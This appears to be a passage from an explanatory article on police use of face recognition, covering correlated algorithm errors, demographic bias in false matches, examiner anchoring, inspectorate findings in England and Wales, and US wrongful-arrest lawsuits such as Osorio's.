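There appears to be little public evidence on how often two face recognition algorithms make the same false matches. Their errors could plausibly be strongly correlated, because both algorithms receive the same blurred image and measure facial resemblance. The image classifiers that Gottschalk and colleagues tested often failed together even when they had different designs and training data. A police force could measure the overlap by running both algorithms on images from solved cases after removing the culprits' photos from the database.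 Every match would then be false, and the force could count how many both algorithms returned.

Two algorithms may also be prone to misidentifying the same groups of people. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that most algorithms tested by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology were more likely to misidentify women, elderly people and people of colour, whose faces tend to be rarer in the training data. In 2019, some software was up to 100 times as likely to misidentify Asian and Black people as white men. In the latest tests, the most accurate algorithms showed only very small differences between groups.

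If an algorithm's false-match rate is ten times as high for one group, a search of a million photos of people in that group returns about 100 look-alikes instead of ten. The witness may also confuse these faces, since people are generally worse at telling apart faces of another race. Seven of the eight wrongly arrested people in the newspaper's investigation were Black, but eight cases are too few to show how much of this was due to the software.

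According to the Dillon complaint, professional face examiners also make mistakes, with an average error rate of about 30% in simulated searches. Seeing the software's results can also make an examiner's errors less independent of the software's. In a 2012 study from University College London, fingerprint examiners were more likely to make a false match with a print near the top of the computer's list.

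An examiner's opinion would be more independent if the candidate list were in random order and without scores. The examiner could also write down any scars, tattoos or other distinctive features in the probe image before seeing the candidates. Neither step would rule out look-alikes who have no obvious differences. To find out how much an examiner adds, researchers would need to compare the errors of the software alone with those of the software and examiner together, using the poor images that police often have.

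### The case for face searches as a source of leads

Police value face searches because a search can suggest a name when an investigation has no other leads. In the invented example, the search narrows a million people to about ten or eleven, and half the time the culprit is one of them. Such a list is useful if detectives investigate the people on it and try to rule them out.

In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, calls face recognition searches a valuable tool when police use them properly. Officers get results in seconds, can identify missing or dead people, and have less need to publish suspects' pictures. After the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, investigators used face recognition along with phone locations and social media posts, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

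Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, says he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition match as the only grounds for an arrest. But in Richardson's case, the only other investigative step Reason could identify was the line-up. A rule that requires "other evidence" offers little protection if police count a witness's choice of a look-alike as that evidence.

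Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* blames police practice rather than the technology. Critics answer that police have repeatedly ignored written warnings. Police in St Louis, Jacksonville Beach and Florence, Kentucky, had policies against relying on a match alone when they arrested Gatlin, Dillon and Osorio. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police face recognition altogether.

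British police have also relied on human checks to make up for the software's errors. An official test found bias in the algorithm for the national police database. In response, *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* expresses confidence that training and working practices protect the public. The inspectorate's findings in November 2026 cast doubt on this. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that investigators did not always corroborate matches before acting. In a Home Office survey, nearly two-thirds of respondents couldn't recall any face-recognition training in the past year. About a third wrongly thought a match was legally sufficient evidence of identity or were unsure.

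The same inspection found that police make more than 300,000 searches a year but generally couldn't show that the searches improved their performance. This may be partly because of poor records, since many forces didn't track what happened after a search. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, accepts that there may be a place for face recognition under limits like those on DNA and fingerprints. It cites the case of Alvi Choudhury, whom police wrongly arrested and held for nine hours.

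Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes asking what reliable, independently obtained evidence would still connect the suspect to the crime without the face match. A line-up identification does not count as independent if the face search is the only reason the suspect is in the line-up. Time cards and phone records do, because they would be the same if no search had taken place.

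American courts are also beginning to set limits. Osorio was arrested over a fraudulent cheque that someone tried to cash in Florence in August 2024. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the detective's sworn complaint attributed the match to "investigative tools" without mentioning face recognition. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective had apparently not shown Osorio's photo to the bank teller who refused the cheque, so the ruling leaves open whether a witness who picks the software's look-alike counts as corroboration.
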